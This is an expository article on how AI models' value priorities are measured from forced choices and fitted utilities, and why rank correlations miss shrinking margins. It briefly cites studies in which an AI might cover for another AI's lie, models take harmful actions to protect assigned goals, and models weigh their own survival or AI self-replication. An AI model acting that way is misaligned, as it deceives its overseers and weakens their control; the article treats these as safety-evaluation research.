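# Utility margins and rank order as evidence that an AI model's value priorities are shifting

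## How a model's choices become an order and a set of utilities

Large language models regularly get requests in which two considerations conflict. For example, a frank answer may hurt the person who asked for it. In research on these conflicts, a *value* is any consideration, such as honesty or fairness, that a model can favour over another. Researchers give a model many such conflicts and record which side it takes. From this record they derive an order of values or a set of *utilities*, which are numbers fitted to the values so that the differences between them reproduce how often the model takes each side. The *margin* between two values is the difference between their utilities.

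An update can shrink the margin between two values without changing their order. Suppose a model chooses honesty over loyalty in 80 per cent of conflicts before an update and in 55 per cent after it. Honesty still ranks above loyalty, but its margin over an even split has fallen from 30 percentage points to 5.

### What it means to prioritise a value

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical conflict. An AI system that monitors other systems discovers that a scientist AI is overstating how well an experimental drug works. Reporting this upholds truthfulness, but going along with the lie protects terminally ill children who will die without the drug. A single choice to report is weak evidence of a model's priorities. A model prioritises truthfulness over protection if it chooses truthfulness in more than half of a large number of such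 conflicts.

A preference ordering describes only a model's behaviour. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, say that a model chooses as if it had preference orderings, and they leave open what happens inside it. The ordering also depends on how the model is asked. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two named values mattered more, both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16, but privacy came first when the same models had to choose actions in dilemmas. Comparing a model's priorities at two dates therefore requires asking in the same way both times.

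### Why track priorities through updates

Providers update models without changing their names, and businesses fine-tune them by training them further on examples from their own line of work. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that changing a model's parameters can alter its behaviour far from the task that motivated the change. In one experiment Kaplan cites, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated questions. Behaviour can also change without an announcement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) documents a component of one model's behaviour that halved over seven weeks under the same model identifier, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places.

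The effect of further training on preferences also depends on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings, then trained them again on a balanced set of opinions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, removed the leaning. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left most of it in place. The experiment measured agreement with the majority opinions of Democrats and Republicans, not margins between values, but it still supports the team's advice to evaluate a model's value preferences throughout its development and reuse.

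Chiu and colleagues add a safety motive, hoping a model's value priorities can act as an early warning of risky behaviour, including kinds nobody has yet thought to test for.

### From dilemmas to choice probabilities

A model's order and utilities are derived from *forced choices*, questions in which the model must pick one of two options, each standing for a value or an outcome. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 outcomes, among them "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" in reply. In most of their experiments, they asked each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, a setting at which the model samples its answer instead of always giving the most likely one, so the same question can get different answers.

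Mazeika and colleagues also asked every question with the options swapped, because position alone can decide the answer. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference in a format that doesn't offer indifference as an answer. In support, they found that utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better when they pooled the answers from both orders. Pooling counts a constant "A" as an even split between the two options, while using only one order would make it look like a firm preference for whichever option came first.

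Other models, like GPT-4o, are affected by the position of the options. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) reports a significant position effect in all 18 model configurations that met its criteria for testing. Ten leaned towards option A and eight away from it, and the largest lean was about 16 percentage points from an even split.

The next step is to count the answers. Suppose a model faces 200 forced choices between honesty and harm prevention. It picks honesty 70 times out of 100 when honesty is option A and 59 times out of 100 when honesty is option B, for a total of 129 out of 200, or 0.645. This share is the *choice probability* of honesty over harm prevention.

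Two models may have the same choice probability for different reasons. Mazeika and colleagues repeat an identical question, so their shares reflect randomness in the model's answers. Chiu and colleagues put 3,000 different dilemmas to each model at temperature zero, which removes nearly all of that randomness, so their shares reflect how the model's choice varies with circumstances. A model could choose truthfulness in 65 per cent of those dilemmas even if it would answer each one the same way every time.

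The forced format also hides how often a model would give a neutral answer if allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) offered 24 models two further answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked which of two values comes first in the abstract, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. A choice probability near one half may therefore reflect indifference, a judgment that depends on details the question omits, or two strong considerations in balance, all of which produce the same count.

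### From choice probabilities to utilities

Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract, so the usual methods work with *log-odds*: the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the choice probability. An even split has log-odds of zero. The invented model's 0.645 has log-odds of ln(0.645/0.355), or about 0.60. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank items from pairwise contests, assumes that these log-odds are simply the difference between two utilities:

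P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

P(A over B) is the probability that the model picks the option standing for value A when the alternative stands for value B. The utilities of the two values are uA and uB, and exp is the exponential function. Equal utilities give a probability of one half. As uA rises above uB, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. Researchers fit this equation by finding the utilities that make the recorded counts most probable. This method creates difficulties when they compare two dates. Sorting the utilities from highest to lowest gives the order.

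For the invented model, suppose the fit at a first date gives the following utilities. All the figures are made up.

| Value | Utility | Margin over the next value | Probability of choosing it over the next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Harm prevention | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Autonomy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.00 | – | – |

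The margin between any two values is the sum of the margins between the *adjacent values* (neighbours in the order) that lead from one to the other. Honesty is 1.00 above fairness, and fairness is 0.50 above loyalty, so honesty is 1.50 above loyalty. The formula predicts that the model picks honesty over fairness about 73 per cent of the time and honesty over loyalty about 82 per cent of the time. The four margins between adjacent values are enough to calculate the predicted probabilities for all ten pairs of the five values. These predictions depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility in the table would not change them, and loyalty is set to zero by convention. Near an even split, each 0.10 of margin changes the predicted probability by about two and a half percentage points, so with a margin of 0.20, the model is predicted to pick autonomy over loyalty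 only about 55 times in 100.

Mazeika and colleagues use an older relative of this formula, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats a utility as something that fluctuates. Each time a question comes up, each option's utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the model picks the option with the higher draw:

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here μA and μB are the average utilities of the two options, and σA² and σB² are their variances, which measure how widely the draws scatter. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws, assuming they are independent.

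In Thurstone's model with both variances at 1, a choice probability of 0.65 corresponds to a difference in averages of about 0.53, compared with 0.60 in Bradley–Terry. Utilities from the two models are therefore not interchangeable, even when they describe the same choices. In Thurstone's model, the choice probability also depends on the variances. If both rise to 4 while the averages stay the same, the probability drops to 0.57.

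Chawla and colleagues treat both formulas as part of one family, in which fixed scores plus random noise decide each choice. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's formula, and Bradley–Terry results if the difference between the two noise terms has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal. For moderate margins like those in the table, the two formulas give almost the same probabilities after rescaling.

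### How three projects score their models

Utility Engineering, by Mazeika and colleagues, fits the Thurstone model to choices between outcomes. Its margins therefore measure gaps between states of the world, such as owning a kayak and lower global poverty, and don't directly measure how much a model values honesty or fairness. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 possible pairs. Asking about all of them would take a lot of compute, so the procedure picks its next questions mainly from pairs whose fitted averages are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far.

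LitmusValues (Chiu et al.) ranks 16 values by a model's choices in dilemmas about AI risk. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels each action with the values that support it, and the values supporting the chosen action score wins over those supporting the rejected one. These comparisons are less clean than a direct question about two values, because one value can support both actions. In one dilemma, care and protection support playing down the risks of a suspect AI system, but protection also supports reporting them accurately, along with professionalism and truthfulness.

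LitmusValues computes Elo ratings from the wins and losses, as in chess, and turns the ratings into ranks. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry utilities in different units. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which compares how current models rank prominent people, companies and countries, fits Bradley–Terry utilities and converts them to Elo ratings by multiplying by 400/ln(10) and adding 1500. On this scale, one unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points, so the invented model's margin of 0.60 would be about 104 points.

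This conversion recovers the size of the gaps between values, which the LitmusValues ranks drop. Chiu and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's top two values are privacy, rated 1168, and respect, rated 1103. Gemini 2.5 Pro's top two are justice, rated 1041, and privacy, rated 1030. If the ratings follow the usual 400-point scale, Claude's gap is a margin of about 0.37, or 59 choices in 100 for privacy. Gemini's is about 0.06, or fewer than 52 in 100 for justice. That is a *near-tie*, a margin so small that the choices are close to an even split.

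*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConflictScope, which takes any set of values the user supplies, generates scenarios in which two of them conflict, and ranks the values based on the tested model's free-text replies. Models favoured protective values such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as user autonomy more, when they replied in free text than when they answered multiple-choice questions.

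### Whether one set of utilities fits

A computer can fit utilities to almost any table of counts, even one that no single order can explain. In the LessWrong post *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Tim fitted Bradley–Terry utilities to a public dataset of conflicts among 3,302 values, with an extra term for questions whose wording favoured one side. The utilities correctly predicted 88 per cent of held-out comparisons for Grok-4 but only 62 per cent for o4-mini, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of that shortfall may come from thin data, since the values are finely divided and many appear in few comparisons.

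Chawla and colleagues ran a more direct test on seven open-weight models. Under any score-plus-noise model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. In the invented example, honesty must beat fairness at least 65 per cent of the time. The models' choices broke this rule more often than chance allows in nearly every combination of model and task. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it picked the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin.

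Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found such loops in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples for their largest models. The two findings are compatible because the models and items differ, and because the rule catches milder departures than loops. Chawla and colleagues often predicted choices better by assuming that a model switches between several orders, each internally consistent. The number of orders varied widely between models. On the car dilemmas, one order was enough to predict the choices of Gemma 4 31B, while GPT-OSS 20B required the equivalent of nearly four. When a model switches between orders that disagree, a fitted margin averages over them, so it could shrink because the model uses one order more often, even if the orders themselves haven't changed.

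## What rank correlations record and what they leave out

A *rank correlation* is a quick way to compare a model's order of values at two dates. It is a number from −1 to 1, where 1 means the orders are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The two most common versions, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, ignore the size of the utility margins.

### How the two coefficients work

Spearman's rho compares the place each value holds at the two dates. A value that was second and is now fourth has a rank difference, d, of 2. With n values and no ties,

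ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where Σd² is the sum of the squared rank differences.

Kendall's tau compares pairs of values. A pair is concordant if the same value is ahead at both dates, and discordant if the other value has taken the lead. With C concordant pairs and D discordant ones,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs, which is 10 for five values.

Rho squares the differences in rank, so one long move lowers it more than several short ones. If the top value of five drops to last place and the others each move up one, four of the ten pairs become discordant. Tau is then 0.2 and rho is 0. If instead the top three values reverse their order and the bottom two swap, four pairs are again discordant and tau is still 0.2, but rho is 0.5 because no value has moved more than two places.

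Tau can also be calculated from margins. Each pair's margin has a sign at each date, and the product of the two signs is +1 if the same value still leads and −1 if the other now leads. Tau is the average of these products over all pairs. A margin that shrinks from 0.60 to 0.0006 therefore contributes +1, as it would if it had grown. Rho loses the same information when the utilities are converted to ranks. If every value keeps its rank, every d is 0 and no pair is discordant, so both coefficients equal 1 however much the margins have changed.

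### Two changes that both coefficients miss

The invented model from the previous section might have changed in one of two ways by a second date. In case A, every utility halves. In case B, honesty falls from 1.50 to 0.95 and the other utilities stay the same. Each cell gives the margin, with the choice probability in brackets.

| Adjacent values | First date | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
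| Honesty over harm prevention | 0.60 (0.65) | 0.30 (0.57) | 0.05 (0.51) |
| Harm prevention over fairness | 0.40 (0.60) | 0.20 (0.55) | 0.40 (0.60) |
| Fairness over autonomy | 0.30 (0.57) | 0.15 (0.54) | 0.30 (0.57) |
| Autonomy over loyalty | 0.20 (0.55) | 0.10 (0.52) | 0.20 (0.55) |
| Rho and tau with the first date | – | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

In case A, all ten choice probabilities move towards an even split. For example, the model used to pick honesty over loyalty 82% of the time and now does so 68% of the time. It may only be choosing more randomly, without any change in what it favours.

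In Case B, only honesty's margins change. Its margin over each of the other four values falls by 0.55, while the six pairs that don't involve honesty keep their probabilities. Honesty still beats loyalty 72 times in 100, but it is almost level with harm prevention. Someone who relied on the model to put honesty first would want to know this, but a rank correlation of 1 would not show it.

If honesty falls by another 0.06, to 0.89, harm prevention leads by 0.01, and honesty's share of the choices between them drops from 51.25 to 49.75 per cent. One pair is now discordant, so tau drops to (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Two values have each moved one place, so rho drops to 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

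Both coefficients would be the same if honesty and harm prevention had swapped utilities, leaving harm prevention at 1.50 and honesty at 0.90. Honesty's share would then have fallen from 65 to 35 per cent. The coefficients can't distinguish this reversal from a change of 1.5 percentage points.

Near-ties also cause false alarms. In case B, the model still slightly favors honesty, but in about one in three samples of 200 choices between the two values, it would choose harm prevention more often. A researcher who ranked the values from one of those samples could report a swap that hadn't happened.

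Counting small margins as ties partly fixes this problem. If the researcher treats any margin below 0.10 as a tie, the version of tau that adjusts for ties is about 0.95 in case B but still 1 in case A. The result depends on the cut-off, and the researcher has to look at the margins to choose one.

### Level, scatter and shape

Psychologists met this problem when they compared people's scores on a battery of tests. Cronbach and Gleser addressed it in a 1952 report, *Similarity between persons and related problems of profile analysis*, and in a 1953 article. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, describes the scheme that came from this work and from an earlier paper by Raymond Cattell. A person's set of scores, or profile, has a level (the average score), a scatter (how widely the scores spread around that average), and a shape, which Cronbach and Gleser defined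 as the information that remains after level and scatter are removed.

Budescu defines shape more narrowly, following the psychometrician Jum Nunnally, as the rank order of the scores. Two profiles then have the same shape if their rank correlation is perfect. Five values can have 120 shapes, one for each possible order, and the invented model has the same shape at the first date as in cases A and B.

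The scheme shows which part of a change each statistic measures. Level is meaningless for fitted utilities unless something fixes the zero point. Scatter falls by half in case A and by about 30 per cent in case B. The product-moment correlation, calculated on the utilities instead of the ranks, is unaffected by level and scatter but depends on their relative spacing. Between the first date and case B it is 0.94, so it reflects the fall in honesty that rho and tau do not detect. Between the first date and case A it is exactly 1, because halving every utility leaves the relative spacing unchanged.

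Cronbach and Gleser's own statistic, the distance D, reflects all three components. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two profiles on each scale. If the utilities at each date are first centred on their own average, D is 0.60 for case A and 0.49 for case B. Case A is the larger change by this measure, although only case B brings honesty within 0.05 of losing first place.

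Budescu points out that D, the distance between two profiles, is hard to interpret because it has no upper limit, whereas a correlation always lies between −1 and 1. He therefore divides D by the largest possible distance, and for two of his four indices he takes the shape of one or both profiles into account when calculating that maximum. This requires every scale to have a highest and a lowest possible score, as test scores usually do. Fitted utilities have no such limits, so for a model's values it is safer to report the margins pair by pair.

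### A correlation of 0.96 with outcomes out of place

A rank correlation is even less sensitive to local changes on longer lists. Swapping two adjacent items lowers rho by 0.1 in a list of five, by about 0.003 among the 16 values of LitmusValues, and by about 0.0001 in a list of 50.

In a large example, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*) tested five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. These covered human life, money, animals, AI power, the model's own survival and world events. Each model made its choices in five task contexts: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a script for a video blog. It could reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing. The team put all 1,225 pairs to each model 20 times per context, with the options reversed in half of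 the repetitions, and fitted Thurstone utilities separately for each context.

The average rho between the rankings from two contexts was 0.96. Yet 60.8 per cent of outcomes, averaged over the models, changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of contexts. The share was 44 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five contexts make ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to show such a change. For any single pair, the share was 21.9 per cent. This figure is more comparable to a comparison between two dates, which also involves only one pair of rankings.

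The formula for rho shows how both results can be true. With 50 items, a rho of 0.96 means the squared rank differences add up to about 833, or nearly 17 per item, so an item typically moves about four places. In one model, Qwen3-30B, 29 of the 50 outcomes moved five places or more across the contexts, but its average rho was still 0.95.

Rho stays high because the outcomes range from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, and no context changes their broad order. Nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom for every model. The changes in rank occurred among similar outcomes. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes concern human life, each describing either one averted death or one added year of healthy life in one of seven world regions. Within that group, the average rho was 0.88, and for Qwen3-30B it fell to 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most.

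Correlations within small groups also need care, because a small change in order can lower them sharply. Only four outcomes concern the model's own survival, so swapping two adjacent ones lowers rho from 1 to 0.8. Mistral Small 4 had a rho of 0.40 on this group in its worst pair of contexts, which two such swaps can produce.

Some of the local changes would matter in a safety assessment. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

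Trhlik and colleagues varied the task and kept the model fixed, so their results don't measure how far an update moves a model's priorities. They do show that changes a researcher would want to know about can occur even when rho is 0.96.

### Why a ratio of utilities is a poor substitute

Trhlik and colleagues also measured changes in the relative size of utilities. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other, ignoring minus signs, and treated the result as an exchange rate. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. At the 95th percentile, this factor averaged 38 across the models and was 155 for Mistral Small 4.

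A ratio of utilities depends on where the zero is. In the invented example, loyalty is set at zero, and honesty's utility is 1.67 times that of harm prevention (1.50/0.90). Setting loyalty at 10 instead adds 10 to every utility, which lowers the ratio to 1.06 (11.50/10.90) but leaves the margin at 0.60.

Ratios also become very large when the denominator is close to zero. With loyalty back at zero, honesty's utility is 7.5 times autonomy's. If autonomy falls from 0.20 to 0.02, the ratio rises tenfold to 75, but the share of conflicts in which the model picks autonomy over loyalty falls only from 55 to 50.5 per cent. Ratios of absolute values also miss changes of sign. If autonomy had moved from 0.20 to −0.20, the ratio would still be 7.5, although autonomy would now rank below loyalty.

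Trhlik and colleagues fixed the utility of "no change from the current state" at zero in every context, so that a positive utility means better than the status quo. But a model's view of the status quo can depend on the context. Mistral Small 4, for example, strongly disfavoured "no change" when writing for Reddit. If a model values "no change" less and the other outcomes as before, the utilities of those outcomes all rise by the same amount, which changes the ratios between them but not the margins. This may account for part of Mistral's factor of 155.

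The median result is harder to dismiss. When the team used the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million as the denominator, the rates still varied by factors of 1.92 and 2.09. The utilities of these sums are probably well above that of "no change", which would keep the denominator away from zero. Ratios also have the advantage over margins that they stay the same when every utility is halved, so honesty's ratio to harm prevention is 1.67 both at the first date and in case A. A uniform increase in randomness alone could not have produced the shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found.

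Still, the factor of 2.47 overstates how much two measurements are likely to differ, because it compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest. Sampling error alone would push that figure above 1. Between a typical pair of contexts, the rates differed by a factor of 1.55. When Qwen3-30B had to answer without reasoning first, its median factor also fell, from more than 2 to 1.36.

The difference between two utilities avoids both problems with zero, because it stays the same when the zero moves and works the same way when one of the utilities is small. But it does depend on the scale, and utilities measured at two dates aren't automatically on the same scale.

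### The case for ranks

Researchers can compare rankings without putting the utilities on a common scale. If honesty has the highest utility, it ranks first whether the units are Bradley–Terry, Thurstone or Elo. A researcher can therefore compare the ranking in last year's Elo table with the one in this year's Thurstone fit, provided the questions were the same.

A model's rank order can also stay much the same when it answers more or less randomly. In a companion experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B compare 15 countries on traits such as life expectancy and "better vibes", at temperatures from 0 to 1. At every setting, the average rho with the rankings at temperature 1 was at least 0.976. Rewording the prompt also made little difference, with an average rho of 0.985. A rank correlation is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether the broad order has held.

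*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer a further argument, because it found "ranking-based" value scores steadier than ratings. The researchers took 10,000 texts for each value in a standard psychological theory of values and had several language models judge how strongly each text supported or opposed the value. In one version, the models rated each text from −10 to 10. In the other, they compared texts with one another, and the researchers converted the comparisons into scores on the same range.

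| Measure | Direct ratings | Scores from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which judges disagreed about support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average change in score after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts ranks higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

The rows for variance and rewording may make the comparisons look better than they are. Kim and colleagues rescale the fitted scores so that the most extreme text scores −10 or 10. A few extreme texts would therefore compress the other scores towards the middle, where they have less room to vary. This compression can't explain the better agreement with human labels, because it doesn't change which of two texts scores higher. Nor can it explain why the judges disagreed less often about whether a text supports or opposes a value.

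The ranking-based scores are fitted utilities with measurable gaps between them, not ranks. Kim and colleagues fit them with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several items and is identical to it when the judge compares only two. The experiment therefore supports asking models for comparisons instead of numbers. Researchers also use comparisons to obtain the margins between a model's values. The experiment did not test whether the rank order is steadier than the margins fitted to the same comparisons.

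Kim and colleagues also measured how strongly a text expresses one value, such as benevolence, rather than how a model prioritizes its values. They fitted each value separately and warn that the scores are not comparable across values, so their method yields no margin of honesty over loyalty.

Their rescaling would hide the halving of utilities in case A if someone applied it separately at each date. It subtracts the average, divides by the spread and stretches the result to fit the range from −10 to 10. Because the utilities in case A are exactly half those at the first date, both sets would become the same five numbers.

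## Fitting utilities that can be compared between dates

Fitted utilities depend on the researcher's decisions as well as on the model's choices. If those decisions differ between two dates, a margin can shrink or widen even though the model has not changed.

### What the fit maximises

The fitting method from the first section, which finds the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable, is called maximum likelihood. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a predicted probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

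log L = Σ w(A,B) × ln P(A over B)

Here w(A,B) is the number of times the model picked A over B, and the sum includes both directions of every pair.

Suppose the record covers only honesty and harm prevention, and the model picked honesty 129 times out of 200. A margin of 0.30 gives a log-likelihood of −132.2, 0.60 gives −130.1 and 1.00 gives −133.7. The log-likelihood peaks at 0.597, the log-odds of the observed share.

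Five values have ten pairs but only four free margins, so the fit usually can't match every share. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, shows that at the peak, the number of wins the fitted utilities predict for each value must equal the number in the record. A value's utility therefore depends on its results against all its opponents and on how often it met each of them.

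### What the choices cannot fix

Because the likelihood contains only differences between utilities, researchers have to choose where to put zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two common conventions: make the utilities sum to zero, or set one chosen item at zero. Both give the same margins, but they differ in which values appear to have moved, as in case B, where honesty falls by 0.55 relative to the other four values.

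| Value | First date, loyalty at zero | Case B, loyalty at zero | First date, mean at zero | Case B, mean at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Harm prevention | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Autonomy | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Loyalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.62 | −0.51 |

With the mean at zero, honesty seems to fall by only 0.44 and every other value to rise by 0.11. The margin of honesty over harm prevention is 0.05 in both versions. The distortion shrinks as the list gets longer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) centres utilities on the mean for sets of 136 to 168 outcomes, where a fall of 0.55 in one outcome would raise the others by only about 0.004.

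To track individual utilities over time, a researcher needs an *anchor*, an option assigned the same utility at every date. Loyalty is the anchor in the table's first two columns. But if the model came to favour loyalty more, all the other values would seem to fall together, and the researcher couldn't tell from the choices whether loyalty had risen or everything else had fallen. An anchor from outside the list of values, such as a small sum of money, has the same weakness, and Trhlik and colleagues' "no change" option shows that a model's view of an anchor can vary. Using several anchors helps because the researcher can at least check whether the margins between them have stayed the same.

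Utilities fitted separately have separate zero points. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) fits one set of numbers to how bad a model considers losing each of its goals and another to how severe it considers various harms, and centres each set on its own mean. An equal score for a goal and a harm therefore doesn't mean that the model weighs them equally. Likewise, if the fits from two dates are centred separately, equal scores for a value don't mean that the model gave it the same weight on both dates.

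Dividing utilities by their standard deviation is riskier than moving the zero, because it changes the margins. Like Kim and colleagues' rescaling, it would hide the halving of utilities in case A. It can also make an unchanged margin seem to change. In case B, the standard deviation of the five utilities falls from 0.53 at the first date to 0.37, so the margin of harm prevention over fairness seems to grow from 0.75 to 1.07, although the model still picks harm prevention 60 times in 100.

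Converting utilities to shares of 100 per cent causes a similar problem. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, estimated the weights that each of 12 models gives to four values of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then converted the weights to shares with an exponential formula. If only one weight falls, every other share rises. The formula also makes gaps look large. GPT-5.2 has a share of 67.6 per cent for beneficence and 6.1 per cent for autonomy, but the underlying weights differ by only about 0.63. With that difference, the fitted model would predict about 65 choices in 100 for a treatment that promoted beneficence over one that promoted autonomy, if the two were otherwise the same.

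Thurstone's model doesn't fix the zero of the utility scale, and it doesn't fix the unit either if the fit estimates a variance for every option, as Mazeika and colleagues' does. Doubling all the averages and standard deviations leaves every choice probability the same. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which compares versions of a model, sets every standard deviation at 1 to stop the unit from drifting between fits. With the standard deviations fixed, the averages move closer together if choices become more random, and it takes further evidence to tell this apart from a change in what the model favours.

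### Reading margins from a model's internal scores

With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a researcher doesn't have to sample answers to a one-word question. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(sA/τ) / Σ exp(sk/τ)

Here sA is the logit of the token "A", the sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the sum, so the log-odds of "A" over "B" are (sA − sB)/τ. If the two logits are 14.2 and 13.6 and the temperature is 1, the log-odds are 0.60 and the model answers "A" about 65% of the time.

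Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is a random utility model, meaning that it adds random noise to fixed scores, as Bradley–Terry does. Suppose each token's utility is its logit plus τ times a random draw from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. If the model always picks the token with the highest utility, its choices have exactly the softmax probabilities. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. At temperature 1, the logit gap is therefore the margin for that question. At temperature 2, the margin would halve, as in case A.

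The proof applies to one question at a time, and it would hold even for a model with no stable preferences. Experiments are needed to test whether the same utilities carry over to other questions. Buchanan and Foster tested this by asking seven open-weight and five closed models to choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. The models' rankings were largely consistent, but the strength of their preferences depended on which other portfolios were offered. When the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, the log-odds between the original two changed. Their index implies a typical change of roughly 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.7 for Gemma 4 31B. The experiment didn't involve values such as honesty, but a change of that size would be much larger than any margin in the invented example.

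Closed models usually hide their logits, so researchers have to ask each question many times and fit utilities to the counts. Sampling adds random error that reading logits avoids. Researchers also have to decide how to treat answers that are neither "A" nor "B". Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on such answers. They don't affect the logit gap, and Buchanan and Foster left them out when fitting utilities to sampled choices.

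Logits are less useful for models that reason before they answer. After a chain of reasoning, the logits show how likely each answer is given that chain, and another run might produce a different chain. The researcher would need to sample many chains to estimate the overall choice probability. Buchanan and Foster used only models that answer immediately.

Switching from logits to counts between two dates can also change a margin, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model's log-odds for honesty are 3 in one dilemma and −1 in another. Averaging them gives a margin of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73 per cent. But the model picks honesty 95 per cent of the time in the first dilemma and 27 per cent in the second, so counting its choices gives an overall share of 61 per cent and a margin of 0.45.

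### Correcting for the position of the options

Reading logits doesn't remove a model's lean towards option A or B. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) reports large biases towards particular options on value questions under all three scoring methods that it compares. Buchanan and Foster therefore ask every question in both orders and combine the two log-odds:

corrected margin = ½ × (log-odds of "A" over "B" in the first order − log-odds of "A" over "B" in the swapped order)

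A lean towards "A" adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels, while the preference between the options remains because it changes sign when they swap places. In the first section's example, honesty's share was 70 per cent as option A and 59 per cent as option B, so the log-odds of "A" are 0.85 in the first order and −0.36 in the second. Half the difference is 0.61, close to the 0.60 from pooling the counts.

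The two methods give very different results when the lean is strong. Suppose the true margin is 0.60 and the lean towards "A" is 3. The model picks honesty 97 per cent of the time when it is option A and 8 per cent when it is option B. Pooling gives 53 per cent, or a margin of 0.11, while Buchanan and Foster's formula gives 0.60. An update that strengthened the lean would therefore shrink the pooled margin, even if the model's preference hadn't changed. Ministral 3 8B showed a lean of about 3 when the two portfolios were identical, putting about 96 per cent of its probability on one label.

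The formula assumes the lean adds a constant to the log-odds. It also fails on sampled answers if the model always gives the same answer in one order, because the log-odds for that order are infinite. An alternative is to add a position term to the Bradley–Terry fit, as sports statisticians do for home advantage, and estimate it separately at each date.

### Unanimous answers and penalties

If a model always picks honesty, no finite margin is the best fit, because a larger one always makes the record slightly more probable. Newman's procedure returns an infinite utility for an item that wins every time, while other programs may stop at a large number that depends on their settings. The problem can also affect groups of values. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that finite estimates exist only if, however one divides the values into two groups, each group has at least one win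 over the other. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a procedure for analysing records that fail this test.

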